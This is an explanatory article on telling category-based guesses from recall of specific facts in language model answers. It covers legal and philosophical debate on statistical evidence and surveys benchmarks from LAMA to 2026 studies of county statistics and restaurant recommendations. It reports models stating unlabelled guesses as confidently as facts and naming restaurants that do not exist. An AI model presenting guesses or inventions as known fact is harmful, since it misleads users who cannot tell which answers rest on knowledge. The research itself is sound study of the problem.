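# Telling category-based guesses from knowledge of a specific entity in language model answers

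## What separates a fact about one entity from a guess based on its category?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. When someone asks it about a particular town, person or product, its answer may draw on text about that entity, or only on what is true of most entities of that kind. An answer of the second type is a category-based guess. Such guesses are often true, and models usually word them as confidently as the facts they have learned, so neither readers nor ordinary tests of correctness can distinguish them from those facts.

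Suppose someone asks a model whether Tornavik, an invented town, has a railway station. The model might reply "No, Tornavik has no railway station" because its training text included a town council page telling visitors that the nearest trains stop 30 kilometres inland. It might give the same reply even if its training text never mentioned Tornavik, because the name sounds like a small town on the Swedish coast and most such towns have no station. Or it might reply: "I have no information about Tornavik itself. Most small coastal towns in Sweden have no station, so probably not."

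Tornavik is an *entity*, one particular thing. It belongs to the *category* of small coastal towns in Sweden. Having a railway station is an *attribute*, a property with one value for each entity (here yes or no). The *category prior* is the distribution of an attribute's values across a category's members. If 80 of every 100 small coastal towns in Sweden have no station, those 80 are *typical members* for this attribute and the 20 that have one are *atypical members*.

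A reply that comes from the council's page is *recall*, because the model produces it from what it learned about this entity. The same reply is a *category-based guess* if it rests only on the category prior and not on anything the model learned about the entity. A *labelled guess* gives the typical value and is presented as a guess based on the category. To guess, the model has to infer a category from the name, and here the name is enough. *Vik* is Swedish for bay, so the ending of "Tornavik" is a *name cue*, a feature of an entity's name that suggests its category.

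A language model uses the same process to recall a fact as to guess. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. A probability of 0.9 for "No" looks the same whether it comes from one page about Tornavik or from thousands of pages about other towns.

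For an entity *e* in category *c(e)*, a category-based guess about attribute *A* is the value *v* for which P(*A* = *v* | *c(e)*) is highest. This guess depends only on the category, so every town that the model places in the same category gets the same answer. A recalled answer depends on *e* itself and can differ between two neighbouring towns of the same size.

An answer can also combine the two. Asked whether Tornavik has a railway station, a model might answer "no" because it has learned that Tornavik lies on a small island, and small islands rarely have railways, even though it has learned nothing about Tornavik's transport. That answer relies on a fact about Tornavik, but it is still partly a guess based on what is typical of small islands.

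### Truth and basis are separate questions

Whether an answer is true is one matter and what it rests on is another. All four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | The model learned from the council's page that Tornavik has no station. It answers "no", and there is none. | The model learned from an old guidebook that trains stop in Tornavik. It answers "yes", but the line has since closed. |
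| **Guessed** | The model has learned nothing about Tornavik. It answers "no" because most such towns have no station, and Tornavik has none. | The model has learned nothing about Tornavik. It answers "no" because most such towns have no station, but Tornavik has one. |

A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't show whether an answer came from knowledge of the entity or from a guess. It marks a lucky guess right along with a recalled fact, and marks an answer based on outdated information about the entity wrong along with an unlucky guess. Telling them apart takes other methods, such as the experiments in which researchers have sorted answers into recall, heuristics and guesswork.

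A guess based on a town's category can still give the reader a true belief if the town is typical. But if 80 towns in 100 are typical and the right answer for those is "no", a model that always answers "no" is wrong about the other 20, which are the ones a traveller would most want to hear about. The reader cannot tell which towns those are, because the model gives the same answer for all 100. Even a well-calibrated model, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, could say "80% sure" about every town, which would not help the reader tell them apart. Labelling the answer as a guess does not change the error rate, but the reader can see that a map is still worth checking.

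### Group statistics and the individual case

Lawyers and philosophers were debating this distinction long before language models existed. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes Mrs Smith, who swerves to avoid a weaving cab at night, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the cab's colour. The town has two cab companies, and six out of ten cabs on the road that night belonged to Red Cab, so the probability that a Red Cab car caused the crash is 0.6. That meets the civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

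Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* traces the best-known variant, the gatecrasher, to Jonathan Cohen's 1977 work. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody can show a stub. They sue John, who was there, and the probability that he got in without paying is 0.7. If that is enough to hold John liable, it is enough to hold everyone in the arena liable, including the 300 who paid. Similarly, a model that answers "no" for Tornavik based on its category would answer "no" for all hundred towns, including the twenty with stations.

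Statistical evidence can be as reliable as an eyewitness and still be treated differently by the law. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as a Blue Bus vehicle. In the second, there is no witness, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The law accepts the witness but typically will not rest a finding on the market share, even though the risk of error is the same.

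Thomson explained the difference causally. If a witness reports that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. The proportion of red cabs in town has no such connection with the accident. Recall has a causal connection of this kind, since the council wrote its page as it did because Tornavik has no station. But Thomson conceded that it is very hard to say why such a connection should matter when it need not raise the probability.

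Enoch and colleagues propose that the difference is whether the belief is *sensitive*. A person's belief that *p* is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had *p* been false. They support this condition with an example about lottery tickets. Before seeing the result, someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost. Someone who has checked a ticket against the newspaper does know, even if the ticket started with better odds and the chance that it won, allowing for misprints, is now also one in a million. Had the checked ticket won, the newspaper would in all likelihood have printed its number. The condition also separates the witness's testimony from the statistic in the bus example. Had the bus belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of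 the buses.

The same condition applies to Tornavik. If the model's "no" comes from the council's page, the model would probably have answered "yes" had the town had a station, because the council would have written a different page. If the "no" is a guess based on the town's category, the model would still have answered "no".

Enoch and colleagues hold that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, but leave open whether knowledge requires sensitivity. They also deny that courts should give up accuracy to get it. They argue that someone choosing a legal system for their children should pick the one that convicts fewer innocent people over the one with the better epistemology. They defend the law's suspicion of statistics by pointing to the incentives it creates. Much the same seems true of models. When the category prior is right 95 times in 100 and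 the model's memory of the entity is unreliable, a user who wants the truth is better off with the guess. Insensitivity is therefore a much stronger reason to label a guess than to withhold it.

Blome-Tillmann objects that sensitivity does not track the distinction it was meant to explain. Sarah cannot afford a stadium ticket and watches the game in a pub every Saturday. One Saturday she passes the stadium, sees people climbing in, and joins them. The court has a photograph of her inside and the figure that 70 percent of those attending were gatecrashers. Had Sarah not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub, so she would not have been photographed inside or found liable. The verdict is therefore sensitive, although the evidence is just as statistical as the evidence against John. It is sensitive because of Sarah's Saturday habits, not because of the 70 percent figure.

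Blome-Tillmann also points out that a false belief can never be sensitive, because the person holds it in the very situation in which it is false. If courts had to meet the sensitivity condition, they would be at fault whenever they convicted an innocent person, but clearly they sometimes do so without fault. For the same reason, the answer from the outdated guidebook and the unlucky guess both fail the condition, so applying it to one answer at a time cannot reproduce the rows of the table above. Enoch and colleagues had already granted that bad individual evidence can be insensitive, but their point is that even good statistical evidence is insensitive.

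A related test, from the philosopher Martin Smith, works better for false answers. A witness's mistake calls for an explanation, but a wrong guess based on market share does not, because such guesses were known to be wrong 30 percent of the time. In the Tornavik case, the guidebook explains the recalled error, while the only explanation for the guessed error is that Tornavik is unusual.

Philosophers still disagree about the right condition. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Michael Pardo, who prefers *safety*, roughly the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers disagree less about the verdict in the blue-bus case. Ross says that defending liability there counts as "heretical" in recent philosophy.

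### Generic statements and their exceptions

Ordinary text more often expresses category priors as *generic statements*, such as "birds fly", than as percentages. These statements generalise about a kind without a word like "all" or "most", and they can be true despite exceptions such as penguins. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) explain in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that generic statements support *default reasoning*. One may conclude from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

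However, a generic is a poor guide to frequency. Almost all insects have six legs and fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry malaria, yet "insects have six legs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria" are both acceptable. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues give these examples in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). They collected generics from web pages and Reddit comments, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each, and checked which word made the rest of the sentence most probable under a language model. "Some" fit best for close to 20% of the generics. A model that turned one of those sentences into a guess about an individual would usually be wrong.

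Models do not seem to treat generics, such as "lions have manes", as plain frequency claims. People accept that statement but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate generics for acceptability, for how common the property is within the kind, and for how well it sets the kind apart. The models weighed commonness against distinctiveness much as people do, though less clearly. These ratings concern general statements, but if the same weighting carries over to questions about individuals, a model's guesses will lean towards a category's distinctive properties even where other properties are more common.

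Several groups have tested how models reason from a category to one of its members. Their experiments supply the relevant facts in the prompt or in a picture, so they are easier than the question about Tornavik, which gives the model only a name.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated an experiment that psychologists had run with adults and four-year-olds. They told models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have a made-up property, such as "the T9 hormone", and asked whether this bear has it. Of ten models that take both images and text, only two, both from the Qwen3-VL family, passed the preliminary tests on recognising categories and understanding "all" and "some". Across 100 categories, both gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears", the same order as in people.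 So at least these two models treat a generic statement about "bears" as weaker evidence about an individual bear than a universal statement about "all bears".

Language models may treat a category-based guess as stronger than it is. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, questions built on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The best, Claude 3 Opus, got 96.5% right on the uncontroversial patterns. The simplest pattern reasons that dogs have a tail and David is a dog, so David has a tail. Asked whether one can reasonably infer this conclusion, the models correctly said yes 80.5% of the time on average. Asked whether it follows deductively, they correctly said no only 25.1% of the time, even though David may be an exception. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that some models may just have a habit of answering "yes". Otherwise, the mistake resembles an unlabelled guess,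 because the model treats something that is probably true of David as settled.

Collections of general knowledge rarely list exceptions, so a system that relies on such a collection may infer that Polly the penguin can fly (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, *Penguins Don't Fly*, 2022). In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024), Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics and used them to probe language models. The models readily applied a kind's properties to its members, but they adjusted less consistently when they met a counterexample. People also overgeneralize. In an earlier psychological study, participants accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of trials, and on almost 20 percent even when they had just judged that male ducks do not. Seven models in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*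 (2024) responded to exceptions much as people do, although their reasoning was not reliably consistent.

The most controlled test, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), uses 900 generated conversations about things with invented names, so models cannot answer from memory. Each conversation states some general rules, then adds facts one at a time and asks after each whether a conclusion still holds. In the conversations about default rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported the conclusion it had already accepted, but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated that conclusion. GPT-5-mini identified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still held in only 20.3% of those turns.

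Other models did far better. The gap between supporting and defeating facts was 9 percentage points for Google's Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3-32B, it was less than one point when the model reasoned at length first, but 67 points when it answered directly. Reasoning doesn't always close the gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its gap was 67 points.

Models can answer from the category even when a picture shows an exception. For *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) gathered 1,601 photographs of things that break a generalisation about their kind, such as a three-legged cat or a lioness without a mane, and matched them with as many typical ones. They asked eleven models questions such as "Does this cat have 4 legs?" Most of the models were less accurate when the picture showed an exception, and asking about "this lioness" instead of "this lion" helped little. Four models did better on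 the exceptions than on the typical cases. Frank and Allaway suspect that these four responded to the oddness of the question, since people seldom ask whether a cat has four legs unless something about it is unusual. If so, some of these models' right answers came from the wording as well as from the photograph.

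## How much of measured factual knowledge is guessing?

Researchers began measuring the factual knowledge of language models in 2019, and within two years others had shown that part of the scores came from guessing. The first three studies below tested BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in words hidden in a text. BERT is far smaller than current models, so its scores show how guesses can be mistaken for knowledge but not how often current models guess. Later studies tested much larger models, but the most detailed of them left out questions with guessable answers.

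### A fill-in-the-blank test

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). They built a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). For each relation, they wrote a template such as "[S] was born in [O]". They then filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the object. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first.

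The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts in 41 relations, taken from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. The larger version of BERT got 32.3% of them right. Petroni and colleagues compared it with a program that extracts facts from text, which scored 33.8% when given the sentences that state these facts and generous help in matching names to entities. They concluded that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text.

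Their own results gave some reason for doubt. A baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer scored 22.03%, and BERT's lead over it depended heavily on the relation. On relations where a subject can have several right answers and share them with other subjects, BERT scored 24.3% and the baseline 21.95%. On the two relations that pair each subject with a different object, such as countries and their capitals, BERT scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.78%. So BERT had clearly learned something about individual places, but on much of the test it did little better than the baseline.

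Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT did better when the right answer was a word that occurred often in its training text, but not when the subject occurred often. This is the pattern to expect from guessing, since a model that recalls what it has read about a subject should do better on subjects it has read more about. They warned that BERT might not be succeeding "for the right reasons". For one sample question, where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT's first five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but the name alone is enough to suggest a list of large Italian cities.

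### Names that give the answer away

Guessing from names was the first kind of guessing that researchers tried to remove from the test. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but this could be guessed because Jean is a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, BERT answered Italian. It also gave wrong answers for three more French-speaking actors: Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

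They then deleted the questions with overly helpful names and called the rest LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They did this in two steps:

1. They deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about people's birthplace, place of death, nationality and languages, they asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common. If the right answer to the original question was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

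The larger BERT's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first step and to 23.0% after the second. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% and then to 20.2%.

The deleted questions were hardly any easier than the rest for a model that was not given the subjects' names. Poerner and colleagues tested this by replacing each name with a vector, a list of numbers that another program had computed for that entity from Wikipedia's text and links. With these vectors, the smaller BERT scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN.

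The fall in the score still does not measure how many answers were guesses. The second step would delete the question about Jean Marais's language even if BERT had learned the answer from text about him. LAMA-UHN also keeps questions that a model can get right without using the name, for example by answering "Paris" whenever it is asked where a person died.

### The same answers to different questions

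In LAMA, a few places account for a large share of the birthplaces, so a model that favours those places will often be right. To remove this advantage, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, collected WIKI-UNI, a new set of Wikidata facts in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA and is about the same size. A model that recalls facts should change its answers to fit the new subjects.

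BERT's predictions were nearly as concentrated on a few answers in WIKI-UNI as in LAMA, even though the true answers in WIKI-UNI are much more varied. In LAMA, the five most frequent true answers to a relation cover 48.03% of cases on average, and BERT's five most frequent predictions covered 57.93%. In WIKI-UNI, the five most frequent true answers cover only 7.78%, but BERT's five most frequent predictions still covered 52.18%. BERT's precision, the share of its first answers that were right, fell from 30.36% in LAMA to 16.47% in WIKI-UNI.

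All answers in WIKI-UNI are equally common, so any five of them can be right in at most about 7.78% of cases. BERT gave one of its five favourite answers in 52.18% of cases, so in at least 44% of all cases it gave a favourite answer that was wrong.

Next, Cao and colleagues gave BERT sentences with the subject hidden, such as "[blank] was born in [blank]", and recorded its probabilities for the second blank. With no subject given, the probabilities could only reflect a prior for the very broad category of people who were born somewhere. The researchers compared this prior with BERT's answers when the sentences included the subjects from WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They called the process "guided guessing" because the wording of the question largely determines the answer and the subject changes it only slightly.

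The same effect explains some apparent progress on LAMA. Other researchers had raised BERT's precision to about 40% by searching for wordings that draw out more of its knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that the wordings that scored better were those for which BERT's predictions with the subject hidden were closer to the distribution of answers in LAMA. Some of these wordings express the wrong relation. For where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, compared with 11.01% for "x used to work in y". For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.58%, compared with zero for "x is y citizen".

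Worked examples helped in a similar way. Cao and colleagues put ten solved cases, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question, and BERT's precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. But when they ranked the right answer only against candidates of the same type, such as a city against other cities, adding the examples raised its rank in 33.05% of cases, lowered it in 31.47% and left it unchanged in the rest. The examples helped BERT predict the right type of answer but did little to help it choose among answers of that type.

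Only some of the fall to 16.47% comes from guesses that stopped working. Evening out the answers also brings in more rare ones, and BERT probably had less chance to learn facts that involve them. BERT didn't guess all of its remaining correct answers either, since a fixed answer would be right in only 1.68% of WIKI-UNI's cases. But WIKI-UNI keeps the helpful names that Poerner and colleagues had deleted, and LAMA-UHN keeps the common answers, so neither score measures recall alone.

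An answer that changes when the question is reworded may also be a guess. For experiments on what happens inside models, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) took LAMA subjects whose Wikipedia pages had few readers and labelled an answer as guesswork if it was among the model's top three for only one phrasing of the question.

### When a guess is good enough to store

Some researchers want to use such guesses to fill the many gaps in public knowledge bases. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, tested whether BERT could do this for Wikidata. LAMA covers only subjects with a Wikipedia page, so they drew a random sample of 3.9 million Wikidata facts that includes many subjects without one. They sorted BERT's answers by confidence and measured what share of the facts it could supply while keeping 90% of its answers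 correct.

For product makers, that share was 86% on LAMA and 3% on the random sample. It fell from 60% to 1% for capitals, but only from 68% to 61% for native languages. BERT had learned the makers of famous products and the capitals of famous places, but a native language can often be guessed from a person's name, whether or not the person is famous.

Veseli and colleagues treat this as a strength, stressing that BERT can predict well even in relations where its training text did not state most of the facts. They estimate that it could expand Wikidata's entries on native languages from 260,000 to 5.8 million, with 82% of its predictions correct. If those predictions rest on names, they are category-based guesses, and many of the wrong ones will concern people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong language. Veseli and colleagues also note that Wikidata generally discourages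 statistical inferences.

OpenAI's much larger models showed the same pattern. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at about 90% accuracy. More than 26 million of them concern just three relations: the language a work is written in, the languages a person speaks and a person's native language. A reader can usually tell a work's language from its title and can often guess a person's language from their name. Human raters checked a sample of the new statements and found that 82% were right for native languages, but only 24% for owners and 14% for capitals. Veseli and colleagues concede that the model "presumably often" infers a person's native language from their name alone.

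GPT-4 showed the same pattern. On facts from the same random sample, 85% of its answers about native languages were correct, but only 25% of its answers about which instrument a musician plays, which can rarely be guessed from a name.

### What newer models have stored and what they can reach

A wrong answer on LAMA could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

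To test whether a model had stored this fact, or *encoded* it, they gave the model the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the bassist's name, and let it continue. They also gave it the same passage and asked for the name. To test whether the model *knew* the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two about who the bassist was and two in reverse, about which band Paterson had formed. They asked each question eight times, and the model passed a question if more than half of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either test with the passage, and as known only if it passed all four questions without it.

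They asked the four questions with and without reasoning, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. This gives five possible profiles for a fact. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Not encoded but known with reasoning |
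|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all of these facts, and most of their errors were failures to recall a fact they had stored. BERT, by contrast, often answered correctly without having stored the fact.

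The last column comes closest to measuring successful guessing. Calderon and colleagues say that such answers may come from reasoning through other facts or from an educated guess, or that their test may have missed a stored fact. The test leaves out the questions on which guessing works best, so the tiny share in this column does not show that these models rarely guess. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, selected the facts under instructions to reject any that could be guessed. The instructions rule out, for example, "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", because the country can be inferred from the city. Of 33,709 candidate answers, only 12,031 passed these checks. The checks would presumably also have removed questions about the native language of someone with a French name.

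Wrong guesses do not appear in the last column. The small model Gemma3-4B answered "Perimeter Wall" when asked what people call the wall around a church at Ollur. The wall is called the Elephant Wall. The model's answer looks like a category-based guess, but the profiles record only whether answers were right, so they can't be used to count errors of this kind.

The model may also have guessed some of the facts counted as encoded from clues in the passage. The instructions include, as a suitable example, an American novelist who has won the National Book Award and whose later book was a finalist for a prize in 2003. A reader who had never heard of the book might well guess the answer, the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off in this test to prevent inference, but a model can guess without reasoning. A further check screened out guessable answers, though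 a language model did that screening too. Still, guessing can hardly explain encoding rates above 90% when many of the answers are as specific as "Bobby Paterson".

### Does the result hold for obscure entities?

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Reasoning narrowed this recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5. So within Wikipedia, the strongest models have stored most facts even about little-read subjects, but they have more trouble recalling them than facts about popular ones.

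However, every entity in the sample comes from a Wikipedia article with an introduction of at least 50 words. Most people, shops, streets and products have no article, and neither does a town like Tornavik. A model may have seen such an entity's name once in a list, or never. Calderon and colleagues describe their facts as relatively prominent and warn that the findings may not carry over to other sources. The high encoding rates therefore don't extend to entities without an article, which are the ones a model has the least to recall about.

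Even for published facts, a model's measured knowledge depends heavily on the choice of questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash had encoded 91.1% of the facts in this sample and knew about 65% of them with reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that the same model, with reasoning, correctly answered only 27.9% of SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions.

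### Does reasoning recall facts or improve guesses?

Reasoning helps language models answer questions like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", though it is not obvious why, since such questions need no calculation. Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found two causes of the improvement.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts in two ways. The first is by giving it extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2% with this filler, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The second is by producing related facts that help the model reach the answer. When asked for the tenth king in a line of kings, Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong one without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right.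 The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. It again named the right king.

Calderon and colleagues also favour recall as the explanation. In models trained to reason, reasoning led to correct answers for 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and for less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. If reasoning mainly produced clever guesses, it should have helped more with the second group. They grant that this doesn't rule out inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

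Related facts can improve a guess too. A model that has listed nine kings has fewer candidates left for the tenth, and a model that recalls a singer's home town can better guess the singer's first venue. Such an answer is part recall and part guess, like the inference from Tornavik's island to its lack of a railway. The model may also invent the related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the reasoning, answers on SimpleQA-Verified were right 41.4% of the time if all the facts were correct and 26.4% if at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

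Training can also help models recall facts they already store. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers given without reasoning, and accuracy on new questions rose by about 27% in relative terms. They removed test questions about any fact used in training, so the models could not have memorised the answers during that training. Before training, the models could usually produce the same correct answers within 256 attempts, which suggests that training made these answers more likely and did not add new facts.

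Repeated attempts cannot show whether a model stored a fact, because a model that tries 256 plausible cities may hit the right one by luck. Yang and colleagues say they do not use their sampling measure as proof of storage. Training on questions also teaches a model which answers are common, even when no fact appears twice. This can't explain all of the gains from training, because they largely carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on. The exception was SimpleQA, where the models rarely answered correctly before training and did not improve meaningfully after it.

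### Have larger models outgrown the criticism?

Current models have largely learned the facts about entities with a Wikipedia article. Gemini-3-Pro could answer 72% of these questions directly, in both directions, even though the guessable ones had been removed. A model could not get that score by guessing from name cues and common answers. Size clearly matters, since the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma3 model to 23% in the largest. BERT's score of 16.47% is therefore not good evidence about current models.

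But the early studies also showed that a right answer to a guessable question is poor evidence of knowledge, and that is still true for larger models. Larger models probably also guess better, because they have learned more about which names, places and products go together, so their scores on guessable questions can rise even if their recall does not improve. The 2026 profiles avoid this problem by leaving out guessable questions, so they do not measure how many of a current model's right answers to those questions are guesses.

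Models usually give an answer even when they fail to recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply with only an answer, and fewer than 5% of the responses were partial answers, refusals or replies that the graders could not assess. GPT-5.2 failed to recall 17.6% of the facts even though it had encoded them, but it still nearly always gave a definite answer.

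## What do these guesses look like for real places, people and products?

Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, which rarely lists the restaurants in one neighbourhood, the share of a county's cropland that farmers fertilise or the options of a minor software package. Several groups have tested how models answer questions about such details. Most counted errors or inventions, but identifying a category-based guess also requires showing that the wrong answer is typical of the category, and few studies have done that.

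### Places

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. About 3,000 ask for an official statistic, such as the average commute or the number of public libraries. The rest compare two counties or draw on local newspapers and Reddit forums.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered every question that asked for a statistic, but only 6.2% of its answers were within 2% of the true figure. The older GPT-4o answered 39.8% of these questions and had the same accuracy. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro also answered every question and had the highest accuracy without web search, at 12.8%. Web search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did much better on questions without a numerical answer, getting 47.0% and 52.5% right, respectively.

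So these models often gave a figure they had not learned, but the scores can't be used to tell where the figures came from. If the average commute in a county is 24 minutes, answers of 26 and 60 are both marked wrong, even though 26 could be a guess based on what is usual in such counties and 60 is very unlikely to be.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, unfinished sentences about 3,142 US counties, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The model completed many of the population sentences with the exact figure, particularly for large counties. For the other statistics they plotted, its answers clustered on a few values, so many counties got the same number.

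We would expect category-based guesses to produce this pattern. The model usually gave several different values within a state, so the categories were not simply the states. A preference for round numbers could also explain some of the clustering.

Buckmann and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model on Llama's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes the sentence. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the statistical model's estimates were better than Llama's own answers. Llama's internal states therefore contained more information about the counties than its answers reflected.

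A model can also be wrong about a category. In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed everything that identified the cities from data on real cities, then had ten models rate how typical each was of what people mean by "a city". The median urban centre in the data has about 110,000 residents. Among the fifth that the models rated most typical for population, the median was 500,000, which is larger than about 90% of urban centres worldwide. The models also rated cities with more infrastructure and higher human development as more typical.

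This experiment used unnamed cities, so it does not show how the models answer questions about a named city. The models may also have rated how well each city fits the word "city" rather than how common such cities are. But if they use the same idea of a city to fill gaps in their knowledge of a little-known one, they will tend to describe it as larger and better equipped than it is.

Errors in restaurant recommendations are easier to see, because some of the restaurants do not seem to exist. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated each request for 320 invented customers who differed in age, income, sex and where they lived. They looked for each name in a database of real venues within five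 kilometres. On average, 31.1% of the names had no match.

Newer models did better. The rate fell from 35.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for its GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to 23.5% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Web search lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate significantly in only two of the five cities. When the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real venues to choose from, the rate dropped to almost zero.

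Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer recorded visits and fewer reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. This may be because models invent restaurants where they have read little about the real ones. Unmatched names were also more common in richer neighbourhoods, with the other factors held constant. Chen and colleagues suggest that these areas may have more niche restaurants that locals know well but that have little online presence.

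An unmatched name may still belong to a real restaurant that opened after the researchers obtained the database in 2024, or that the database missed. Chen and colleagues checked the names against listings from 2026 and found almost the same ranking of neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.986. The same neighbourhoods come out worst with either source, but the overall rate could still be lower with the newer listings.

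The rate also does not distinguish between kinds of unmatched names. A made-up "Mario's Trattoria" in an Italian neighbourhood would look like a category-based guess, while a real restaurant from another city would be a remembered name given for the wrong place. Both count as hallucinations here, so the study gives good evidence that models name restaurants that are not there, but only suggests that they choose names typical of the area.

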